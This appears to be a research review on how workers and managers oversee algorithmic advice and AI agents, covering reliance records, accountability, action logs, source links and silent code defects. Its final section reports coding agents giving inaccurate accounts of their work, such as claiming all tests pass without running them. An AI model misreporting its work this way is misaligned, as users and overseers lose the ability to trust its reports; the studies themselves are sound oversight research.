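Lu and Zhang's results suggest that explanations help people who have plenty of other information. That doesn't explain the results from the employment service. Counsellors there usually registered jobseekers in person and could ask them questions, so they probably knew more about each case than many loan evaluators did, but explanations still seem to have made their decisions worse.

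The settings differ more clearly in why people disagreed with the algorithm. Evaluators made good overrides when the algorithm's reasons did not fit together, but Wang and colleagues found no benefit when the person and the algorithm merely judged differently. The counsellors' disagreement over college education was of this second kind. Many of the planners' overrides probably were too, since they rested on the planners' own stories about why sales had risen or fallen.

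An evaluator can often resolve an apparent contradiction by reading the applicant's file, but a counsellor can't tell from one graduate whether graduates in general stay unemployed longer. The model had data on thousands of people to answer that question, while the counsellor had her experience and intuition. Heatmaps helped inspectors who, like the evaluator, could check the individual case themselves, by seeing whether a component was missing.

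Employees may struggle to tell the two situations apart. A counsellor who sees "college education" on a list of risks could easily take it as proof that the model was broken, just as a loan evaluator would with a real contradiction. Wan and colleagues suggest telling counsellors why the model might associate a degree with higher risk. They also note that counsellors never found out whether their assessments had been right, and propose showing them their own errors and the model's. They did not test either idea.

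Feedback has increased people's use of algorithms in other settings. Besides the dashboards at Zara, *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) in which managers could make hiring decisions themselves or leave them to an algorithm. Telling managers how well they had done raised the share who chose the algorithm from 34% to 50%. Such feedback could reduce bad overrides, but it could also discourage good ones if it gives only an overall score. Counsellors would learn more from results for each type of override, such as how often the graduates whose ratings they lowered had found work within a year.

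This account comes from comparing organisations that differed in many other ways. Tapestry replaced one algorithm with another, while the lenders and the employment service added reasons to an algorithm's output. In the lending experiments, evaluators may also have judged some cases better than the algorithm did. A single lender could test the account by randomly showing or hiding the algorithm's reasons and recording which reason each evaluator objected to. It could later check whether objections to contradictions had been right more often than objections to surprising factors. To check this fairly, it would have to approve some loans that its evaluators wanted to refuse, because it can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

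## When an evaluator can see how often a worker follows the AI

The experiments with planners, loan evaluators and counsellors varied how much employees could see of an algorithm. An employer can also keep a record of how often an employee follows the AI and let a manager read it. An employee who knows about the record might follow the AI more often, because an override that goes wrong would look bad, or less often, because constant agreement could look like laziness.

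### Freelancers competing for more work

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested this with 450 US freelancers hired through Upwork in July 2025. The workers each sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They chose a category for each photograph and then saw the AI's choice. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's, but could not pick a third. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it might do well on images people find hard but miss some that look easy.

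The job paid $10. Workers knew that 30% of them would get an offer to repeat it for $20, and that scores from a human resources (HR) specialist would guide the choice. Almog randomly assigned them to three groups, which differed in what the specialist would see:

- the worker's final accuracy
- final accuracy and how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer
- the same two figures, after an assurance that all candidates had a strong track record on Upwork

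All the workers also knew that the specialist had instructions to score them only on how accurate they were likely to be in another round of the same task with the same AI, so they had little obvious reason to use the AI less.

The second and third groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combines them in the main analysis:

| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees switching |
|---|---|---|
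| Switches, as a share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches, as a share of disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| First answers right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time spent on first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |

Almog's main result is that switching fell from 30.5% to 26.2% of images. Those figures include images on which the worker and the AI already agreed, where there was nothing to switch. As a share of disagreements, switching fell by 8 percentage points. The drops in switching and in final accuracy are both statistically significant (p < 0.01), while the small difference in first answers could be due to chance. Over 50 images, a worker whose switching was visible switched about two fewer times and made one or two more mistakes.

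The effect was similar for men and women, for people with and without degrees, and for new and experienced users of the site. It was also about the same for the first ten images and the last ten.

### Workers did not drop the worst advice

Almog's figures show that workers whose switching was visible rejected some of the AI's good advice, so they lost accuracy by using it less. Workers whose switching was private made 30.5 switches per 100 images, and the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 23.8 points, an average of 0.78 right answers per switch. If they had given up 4.3 of those switches at random, they would have lost about 3.4 right answers per 100 images. Workers with visible switching gained 20.3 points from the AI, 3.5 less than the private group. When Almog cancelled 14% of the private group's switches at random in a simulation, the gain was 20.4 points.

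This result is worse than Almog's model of the decision suggests. In the model, a worker believes that her first answer is right with probability p and that the AI is right with probability κ. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to penalise AI use, she switches only when p is below κ − λ, where λ is the size of the penalty, measured in accuracy. With an 85% accurate AI and a penalty of 10 points, she would keep any answer she was more than 75% sure of. She would forgo only the least helpful switches, each of which would raise her chance of being right by at most 10 percentage points.

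The workers seem to have passed up switches worth about 0.8 each. Either they expected a very large penalty, or they could not tell which of their own answers were doubtful. The second seems more likely with blurred photographs. Workers whose switching was visible also looked at each image about two seconds longer before answering, though this result was borderline, and their first answers were not detectably better.

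### What the workers feared

Almog looked for the reason in a second part of the job, which workers did not know about in advance. The company would leave public feedback on their Upwork profiles, and each worker could choose one of three sentences to end it. Workers in the two groups with visible switching also learned that the feedback would state whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

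| Sentence chosen | Switching private | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Has the right skills | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Has confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

The share choosing confidence more than doubled, and Almog concludes that workers feared heavy AI use would make them seem unsure of their own judgement. That conclusion fits a later questionnaire, in which 283 of the workers rated how important it was to signal each trait to employers. Confidence in one's judgement ranked last for work in general but first for work with AI.

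The choice of sentence is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Almog's instructions to the visible groups added that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers and that the chosen sentence could help with this. Workers may have picked the sentence that best addressed that worry. Even so, effort remained the most popular choice. The drop in switching is better evidence that the worry was real, because it happened before anyone read those instructions. About 30% of the workers in the visible groups asked Almog to leave their AI use out of the feedback, and Almog then left it out for everyone.

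The assurance about workers' track records did not reduce the effect. Almog had expected the third group to fall between the other two, but its members switched on 25.9% of images, compared with 26.5% in the second group, and their accuracy was almost the same. Some said that the assurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they used less AI to try to meet them. Almog likens the assurance to the knowledge an evaluator gains from working with someone repeatedly. But one sentence to a stranger conveys much less than years of shared work, so the result is weak evidence of how an established employee would behave with a manager who knows her.

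Participants also had motives besides money. Almog (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a companion experiment on Prolific in which other people's opinions had no effect on pay. Participants still used the AI less when they were concerned about how others saw them, which reduced their chances of a bonus.

### Workers penalised AI use in others

The fear had some basis. Almog rehired some of the workers and asked 93 of them, all from the visible groups, to score 20 profiles of other rehired workers from 0 to 100. Each profile showed only the worker's accuracy and AI use in the first job. A higher score made a worker more likely to become the evaluator's partner in the second job, and evaluators would earn $0.25 for each correct answer their partner gave, so they had good reason to favor accurate workers.

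Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and each extra point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. By these estimates, someone who was right 70% of the time and switched on 20% of images would score slightly higher than someone who was right 80% of the time and switched on 50%. The 93 evaluators had all recently done the job themselves, with someone watching how often they used the AI. AI use had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of them, and for 69 of those the effect was negative.

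Almog treats the penalty as a prejudice because the second job involved the same AI. But among people with equal final accuracy, those who switched less must have got more answers right by themselves or chosen their switches better, and an evaluator could reasonably take either as a sign of skill. The penalty was a mistake only if those who switched less did no better in the second job, and we can't tell that from the scores alone.

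Almog cites a similar finding from Yang and colleagues (2025). Physicians who were given descriptions of colleagues thought less of the clinical skills of those who relied on generative AI.

### A weaker AI could reverse the result

The AI judged these images more accurately than any of the workers, and every worker became more accurate with its help. Even the private group followed it too little. Its members were right 79.1% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always switched to the AI's answer. In these conditions, almost anything that makes people use an AI less will make them less accurate.

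With a weaker AI, the same reluctance could help. Suppose that of every 100 switches, 30 corrected a mistake, 45 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 25 replaced one wrong answer with another. Workers would then end up with 15 fewer right answers per 100 switches. A record that discouraged 4.3 switches per 100 images would prevent a net loss of about 0.6 right answers, even if workers got no better at choosing which advice to reject.

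Almog's freelancers assumed that an evaluator would dislike heavy AI use, but staff at a company whose managers urge everyone to use AI might expect the opposite and start accepting advice they doubt. Almog's model can represent this with a negative penalty. In the model, pressure in either direction makes someone who already switches at the right point less accurate. Real workers rarely start at that point, so some pressure may happen to push them towards it, but a manager who sees only how often they follow the AI can't tell whether it has.

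Many workplace tools would also produce a cruder record than Almog's, because they show their advice first and can record only whether the final decision agrees with it. In the private group, final answers matched the AI's on about 83% of images, but in more than half of those matches the worker had reached the same answer alone. A manager who saw only the 83% figure could easily conclude that the worker does whatever the AI recommends.

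A fairer record would separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones, as the measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues do. Almog's evaluators did not have that breakdown. To provide it, a company would have to know which decisions were right. That is easy for photographs with known labels and much harder for loan refusals.

### Accountability for accuracy has a different effect

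Older research suggests that accountability helps people resist wrong automated advice. Much of this research used a simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a version in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that told them when to press. Across 100 such events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

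Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The aid still helped overall, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it, compared with 84 without it.

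In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces errors in using an automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have this effect.

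These results don't contradict Almog's, because the two experiments held people accountable for different things. All of Almog's freelancers were accountable for their accuracy. Those whose evaluator could see how often they used the AI were also accountable for that, and this added accountability caused the harm. Skitka and colleagues did not show anyone a record of how often a student had followed the aid.

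Extra care could also help the students more than the freelancers. Students who doubted the aid could check a gauge that was never wrong, while freelancers who doubted the AI could only look longer at the same blurred photograph. Accountability for accuracy should help most where people have something reliable to check but have been neglecting it, as often happens when workers are supposed to check an invoice against its purchase order.

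A smaller experiment suggests that accountability may also matter more when the automation is weak. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the weaker aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The result needs to be replicated because each of the four conditions had few students.

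Professionals may respond less to such instructions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance, perhaps because pilots already answer for so much in their ordinary work that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, so this doesn't show that making pilots feel accountable would help.

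#### Accountability for checking

An employer could instead hold people responsible for checking the AI's output. Le and Kunz (2026) report six experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 service employees, in *When humans stop thinking*. People with little accountability for monitoring an AI's output were more likely to confirm output that contained errors. The effect was stronger when the task was complex or the workload heavy. Holding people accountable for the results of their work weakened the link between complacency and acting on the AI's mistakes.

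This supports the idea that it matters what workers are held accountable for. A worker who is accountable for checking the AI's output gains nothing by avoiding the AI, and can follow it as often as she likes once she has checked. But one of the outcomes Le and Kunz measured was willingness to evaluate the output critically, and people who say they are willing to check may still miss errors.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered a trial that could separate these kinds of accountability more clearly. Participants forecast demand for products with an AI's help, and the researchers measure the weight they give its advice and the size of their errors. In the first experiment, with about 400 people, either the participant or an outside analytics team is responsible for errors the AI makes. The second, of the same size, divides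 accountability into three parts:

- liability, or who takes the blame
- auditability, or whether someone monitors performance
- contestability, or whether the user can challenge the AI's output

The trial runs until December 2027 and has no results yet. It could show whether monitoring alone changes how much people rely on advice, or does so only when they also expect blame. Almog's experiment combined the visible record with the worker's chance of a better-paid job.

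### Employees who know that a system logs them

Research on computer security has studied more directly how people react to a log of their own actions. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015), in *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, surveyed 318 employees of a US university who could open the academic records of about 1.5 million people. Each read a story about a colleague who looked at records without a valid reason, and then saw four versions of the system's login screen. The screens showed or hid four features in random combinations:

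| Feature on the screen | Rise in felt accountability (scale of 3 to 21) |
|---|---|
| Log of the user's activity | 1.21 |
| Signs that someone audits users | 1.12 |
| The employee's own photograph, name and job title | 0.79 |
| Colleagues who are online | 0.32 |

For each screen, employees rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to do what the colleague in the story did. Each extra point of felt accountability was associated with a rating 0.19 points lower. Through its effect on felt accountability, the activity log lowered the intention to break the rules by about 0.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). The paper calls the effect of accountability very large, but that description is based on multiplying 0.19 by the full range of possible changes in accountability, a far larger change than any feature on the screen produced.

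An earlier study by the same team, *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (2013), also found that awareness of logging and auditing, among other factors, lowered such intentions. Neither study measured whether people opened fewer records. People may also react more strongly to a log they see for the first time in a survey than to one they have seen daily for a year.

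More importantly, these studies concern violations of a policy, not advice from an AI. Everyone at the university knew that looking up records out of curiosity was wrong, so employees knew how to look good. Logging can make people follow a rule like that, but there is no agreed standard for how often someone should follow an AI, and a log doesn't show which advice to reject. A worker who knows that a manager will read her reliance record has to guess what the manager would like to see, and Almog's freelancers guessed that it was independence.

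### Can people's own justifications serve as a record?

A company could ask employees to write down why they made each decision, instead of counting how often they agree with the AI. A reviewer could then judge the reasoning, and having to explain their decisions might make employees think more. But these explanations are useful as an audit trail only if they show what part the AI played.

The October 2026 trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin suggests that an evaluator who reads workers' justifications often won't see how much they followed the AI. The 50 practitioners took the AI agent's randomly assigned side in 86% of their analytical decisions, but only 15% of the practitioners mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. Their own preferences would have matched a randomly assigned side half the time. If those preferences determined every decision that the agent didn't, the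 agent determined about 72% of the decisions (0.72 + 0.28 ÷ 2 = 0.86). In those decisions, the practitioner would have chosen the other option if the agent had argued for it.

The practitioners may not have been hiding anything. They were asked to defend their choices, and a good argument for a statistical method is equally good no matter who suggested the method. An auditor who read their answers would have found competent reasons for each choice, but no sign that the practitioners would have defended the opposite choice just as competently if the AI had suggested it.

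Workers may also have a motive to leave the AI out of their written justifications. Almog's freelancers accepted a lower chance of being right in order to seem less dependent on AI, and omitting a sentence from a memo is a much smaller sacrifice. Almog also cites Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), who found that people under-report their AI use even in a university survey, where little depends on the answer. If a company penalises AI use, or staff believe it does, these justifications will probably become less accurate just when managers most want to rely on them.

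Storing the AI's advice next to the employee's justification would help somewhat. Most of the practitioners repeated the agent's arguments, so a reviewer with both texts could have seen the resemblance. An action log could provide the agent's side of the exchange. But resemblance doesn't prove influence, because an expert may have held the same view before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers could measure the practitioners' deference only because they had randomised the advice.

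A company can measure reliance more directly by asking workers for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, as Almog did. This records each change of answer as it happens, without depending on what workers remember or admit. It also adds time to every case and reveals the switches that Almog's freelancers tried to avoid. A company could keep these records for research and withhold individual figures from anyone who decides on pay or promotion, but Almog did not test whether workers would trust it to do so.

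## Checking an AI agent's work from its action log and sources

An action log helps a worker check an AI agent's work, unlike a reliance record, which helps a manager check the worker. Checking an agent is hard because the worker usually did not watch it work. An agent may open dozens of web pages before it returns one ticket price. If it chose the wrong ticket type on the fourth page, the price it returns can look as plausible as the right one.

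### A web-browsing agent and its standard log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find such errors in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web and runs code. Its log shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

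In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

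These counts are generous, since only one of the ten recipe lists was fully correct. The researchers accepted three incomplete lists as reasonable. Another list had an error that the participant had noticed and tolerated, and the researchers did not count it as wrong.

In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

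In half of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants affected noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because she happened to be watching then.

Participants missed many errors even though they all had a detailed log. Because everyone had it, the study can't show whether the log helped. Many participants focused on the final answer, or investigated only if something in it looked wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

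### Three shorter displays

Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a written summary with links from its phrases to screenshots
- a checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made

Twelve people, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, used these displays to judge whether the results of finished tasks were correct. They could still open the full log. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

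| Display | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked summary | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the checklist may have done best because its tasks contained more obvious errors. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

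Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can make a mistake while following a sensible plan, for example by going to the right website and reading the price for the wrong day. A flowchart shows the plan clearly but leaves out the details that would reveal such a mistake.

### Faster detection without more errors caught

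For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each item had a green tick if the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants judged four results with this display and four with the standard log. Half the results were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each one.

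The paper reports differences as *Hedges' g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Standard log | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
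| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display, a difference of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation (about 62 seconds). Because there were so few participants, the confidence interval is wide, ranging from much faster to slightly slower.

The difference in accuracy is two judgements, with 37 of 48 correct using the new display and 35 using the standard log. The averages in the paper also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so there is no sign that the new one helped them catch more errors. The difference arose because people rejected two right results with the standard log and none with the new display.

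With the standard log, people were about equally confident whether they had missed an error (3.64) or caught one (3.54). With the new display, they were more confident when they had missed an error (4.82) than when they had caught one (4.23). If this finding is confirmed, people's confidence would be a poor guide to which results need rechecking. But the confidence interval barely excludes zero, and the comparison is based on only 11 missed errors with each display.

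The green ticks may have caused the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The display therefore repeated some of the agent's mistakes more prominently. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect the ticks, but did not test a version without them.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays. People are unlikely to redo tasks at work, because they would lose the time the agent had saved.

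Even with the new display, participants tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said he could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. An ordinary log doesn't record pages the agent never opened. The list of assumptions helped somewhat, because it showed choices the agent could have made differently.

### A spreadsheet agent that pauses at each step

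A worker who reads a log after an agent finishes has to find errors that may already have affected many later steps. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested PISTA, an Excel agent that lets users check its work while it runs. PISTA pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps, explains the step, and shows the formula and cells involved. If it calculates revenue from the wrong column, for example, the user can correct that step with a short instruction. PISTA then redoes the later steps and keeps the original version for comparison.

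Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| | Summary only | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Average length of an instruction | 27.6 words | 12.9 words |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

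The average issue counts correspond to totals of 34 with PISTA and 28 with the other agent. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and PISTA flagged some of the issues. The agents could also have made different numbers of errors, so these counts don't show what share of the errors people caught.

PISTA made corrections easier. Participants wrote fewer and shorter instructions, and some said they had hesitated to ask the other agent for a correction because it might redo everything and break the spreadsheet. But the paper gives no separate count of the issues people fixed, and the spreadsheets were hardly better. The gain was 3 percentage points, which with five requirements per task is about one extra requirement met for every seven people.

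There is better evidence that PISTA helped people understand what the agent had done. Their explanations covered more of the agent's steps, formulas and reasons, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). This could help an analyst who has to defend a spreadsheet to a client, even if PISTA doesn't reduce the number of errors in it.

Participants also trusted PISTA more, and one said that, as a result, he "didn't feel the need to be as thorough." Sabouri and colleagues consider this trust well founded because people had watched the work being done. But the results were about equally good with both agents, so greater trust could easily lead people to check too little. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that shows the underlying formulas.

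The researchers conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough. Their experiment can't establish this, because the other agent provided no log to review. A fairer test would give some people PISTA's explanations and formulas only after PISTA had finished. Frequent pauses may also lose their effect over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to them.

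### Source links and claims matched to evidence

Many AI tools link their answers to sources, but people rarely follow the links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that participants checked references most often on ChatGPT. Even there, they hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%. They often accepted answers without looking at the references, including on systems whose references were less accurate.

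*When Should I Trust This?* cites evidence that people engage more with sources when the evidence from them appears within the answer, for instance under a drop-down button. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) extended this idea with a tool that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. The tool also lists relevant claims that the papers make but the answer omits.

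In the PaperTrail experiment, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. While editing, they could question a chatbot about the papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, which linked sentences in the chatbot's answers to passages in the papers. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of source link and had no condition without links.

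| | Ordinary links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Reliance here means how little of the draft people changed. Ignoring common words such as "the", the researchers counted the words a participant added, deleted or replaced, divided that number by the length of the longer version, and subtracted the result from 1. If a draft has 160 words after common words are removed and someone replaces 40 of them, reliance is 1 − 40 ÷ 160 = 0.75.

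#### Why did lower trust not lead to more editing?

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface took attention away from editing, but extra effort is probably not the main reason. Although participants found PaperTrail less usable and some called it cluttered, they reported almost the same mental workload with both interfaces and sent the chatbot about as many messages with each.

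Another suggestion is that people trusted PaperTrail as a whole because it seemed transparent, even as they came to doubt the language model. The questionnaire measured only trust in the model, so the data can't confirm or rule this out.

There is little evidence for another of the researchers' suggestions, that PaperTrail raised some people's trust and lowered others', so that the effects on editing cancelled out. If that had happened, trust scores should have been more spread out with PaperTrail, but their standard deviation was 1.24, compared with 1.22 with ordinary links. People who trusted the model less should also have edited more, but the correlation between trust and reliance was only 0.06 with PaperTrail, compared with 0.57 with ordinary links. In a sample of 26, however, a true correlation of 0.4 could produce a figure as low as 0.06.

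Lack of time is a better-supported explanation. The researchers asked people to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question. More than half the participants mentioned time pressure, and one said it made him depend more on the AI and check less. Someone who doubts a claim but has no time to look it up may leave it in. The researchers did not vary the time limit, though, so this explanation relies on what participants said about themselves.

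The experiment's design suggests another reason. PaperTrail checked the chatbot's answers, not the draft participants were editing, so a participant could lose trust in the model because of an unsupported claim in an answer and still find nothing to change in the draft.

The reliance score also doesn't measure whether the edits were right. Someone who corrects the only false number in a 160-word draft scores 0.99, while someone who rewrites half of it for style and leaves the false number in scores 0.5. On average, people rewrote about as much as before, but PaperTrail could still have helped them fix errors.

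The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, mostly because they hardly engaged with the tasks or because the system was too slow. The results may therefore overstate how much attention busy staff would pay to such a tool.

### Hidden errors in code that passes its checks

A coding agent's log often ends with a list of tests that its code has passed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when such checks miss an error. The results cover 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills, who were each given six short tasks to do with a coding agent. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not detect, in the other two.

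Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, they fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the code. The table shows how far they got:

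| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a check aimed at a specific risk. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its work, might not reveal this. Entering a $50 charge and then a $50 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. The largest group of failures came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example.

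Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Those who caught a defect also needed time to repair it, so the difference doesn't show that asking people to take longer would help. Skill seems to matter more. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

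Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose better what to check. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from participants realising that the experiment contained hidden errors. One said he had begun to suspect "a trap". People who rarely encounter errors at work would have less reason to look for them.

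Seeing a failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so this is weak evidence of how quickly caution fades.

The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The researchers also designed the checks to miss these defects, but tests that agents write for themselves can be just as uninformative. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages. The agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's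 own tests was almost no evidence that the code worked.

### Are the logs accurate?

A log can mislead even careful readers, as the pizza order shows. Its reliability depends partly on who wrote each entry. Software can record every command an agent runs, without any input from the agent. But agents also write descriptions of their work, and those are usually easier to read.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that an agent's closing summary referred, on average, to only 9.4% of the actions it had taken. Low coverage is partly unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical summary made four claims. It does no harm if the summary mentions the steps that matter, but the study did not measure whether summaries did so.

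Claims that no logged action supports are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" although its log showed that it had only searched through test files and never run the tests. Another said it had sent its changes to a shared copy of the code, but it had never run the command to do so.

The study doesn't establish how common unsupported claims are. A language model judged 35.3% of the claims unsupported, but its judgments were unreliable. On a sample of 99 claims, it found support in the log for 66, while a person who read the same logs found support for 36. The researchers regard 35.3% as a minimum and draw no conclusions from it. The sample included only claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so it doesn't give a reliable overall rate either.

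Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their summaries tended to resemble the plan rather than the work (correlation 0.55). Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. If its summary mentions an edit and a test run, both match the plan but only the edit matches the log. Part of this correlation could come from the method. The researchers compared both the plan and the summary with the same log, so if their software misclassified the actions in a session, both would seem to differ from what the agent did.

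*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 339 false or unsupported claims from real coding sessions, including overstated success, misreported observations and faulty technical explanations. The researchers looked for cases where a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the error, so their collection leaves out every false claim that the user believed.

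A record made by software is better evidence of what an agent did, but it may not show whether the action worked. For example, an agent can click "add to cart" on a website that fails to respond. The user has to look at the cart to confirm the order.

Evidence in a log can be hard to find. In a test reported in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), six AI auditors examined the log of a research agent that had claimed 58.7% coverage for part of an astronomical dataset. The log included the true figure, 44.3%, but the dataset's summary only referred to another file that contained it. Three of the auditors missed the error.

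## What has been tested in working organisations and what has not

People in the experiments on action logs and source links worked on tasks set by researchers, usually for an hour or two, and lost little if they missed an error. A company that adds such a feature needs to know how its staff will use it on ordinary cases months later. The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial that gives the feature to some employees and not others, then records how both groups respond to correct and incorrect advice.

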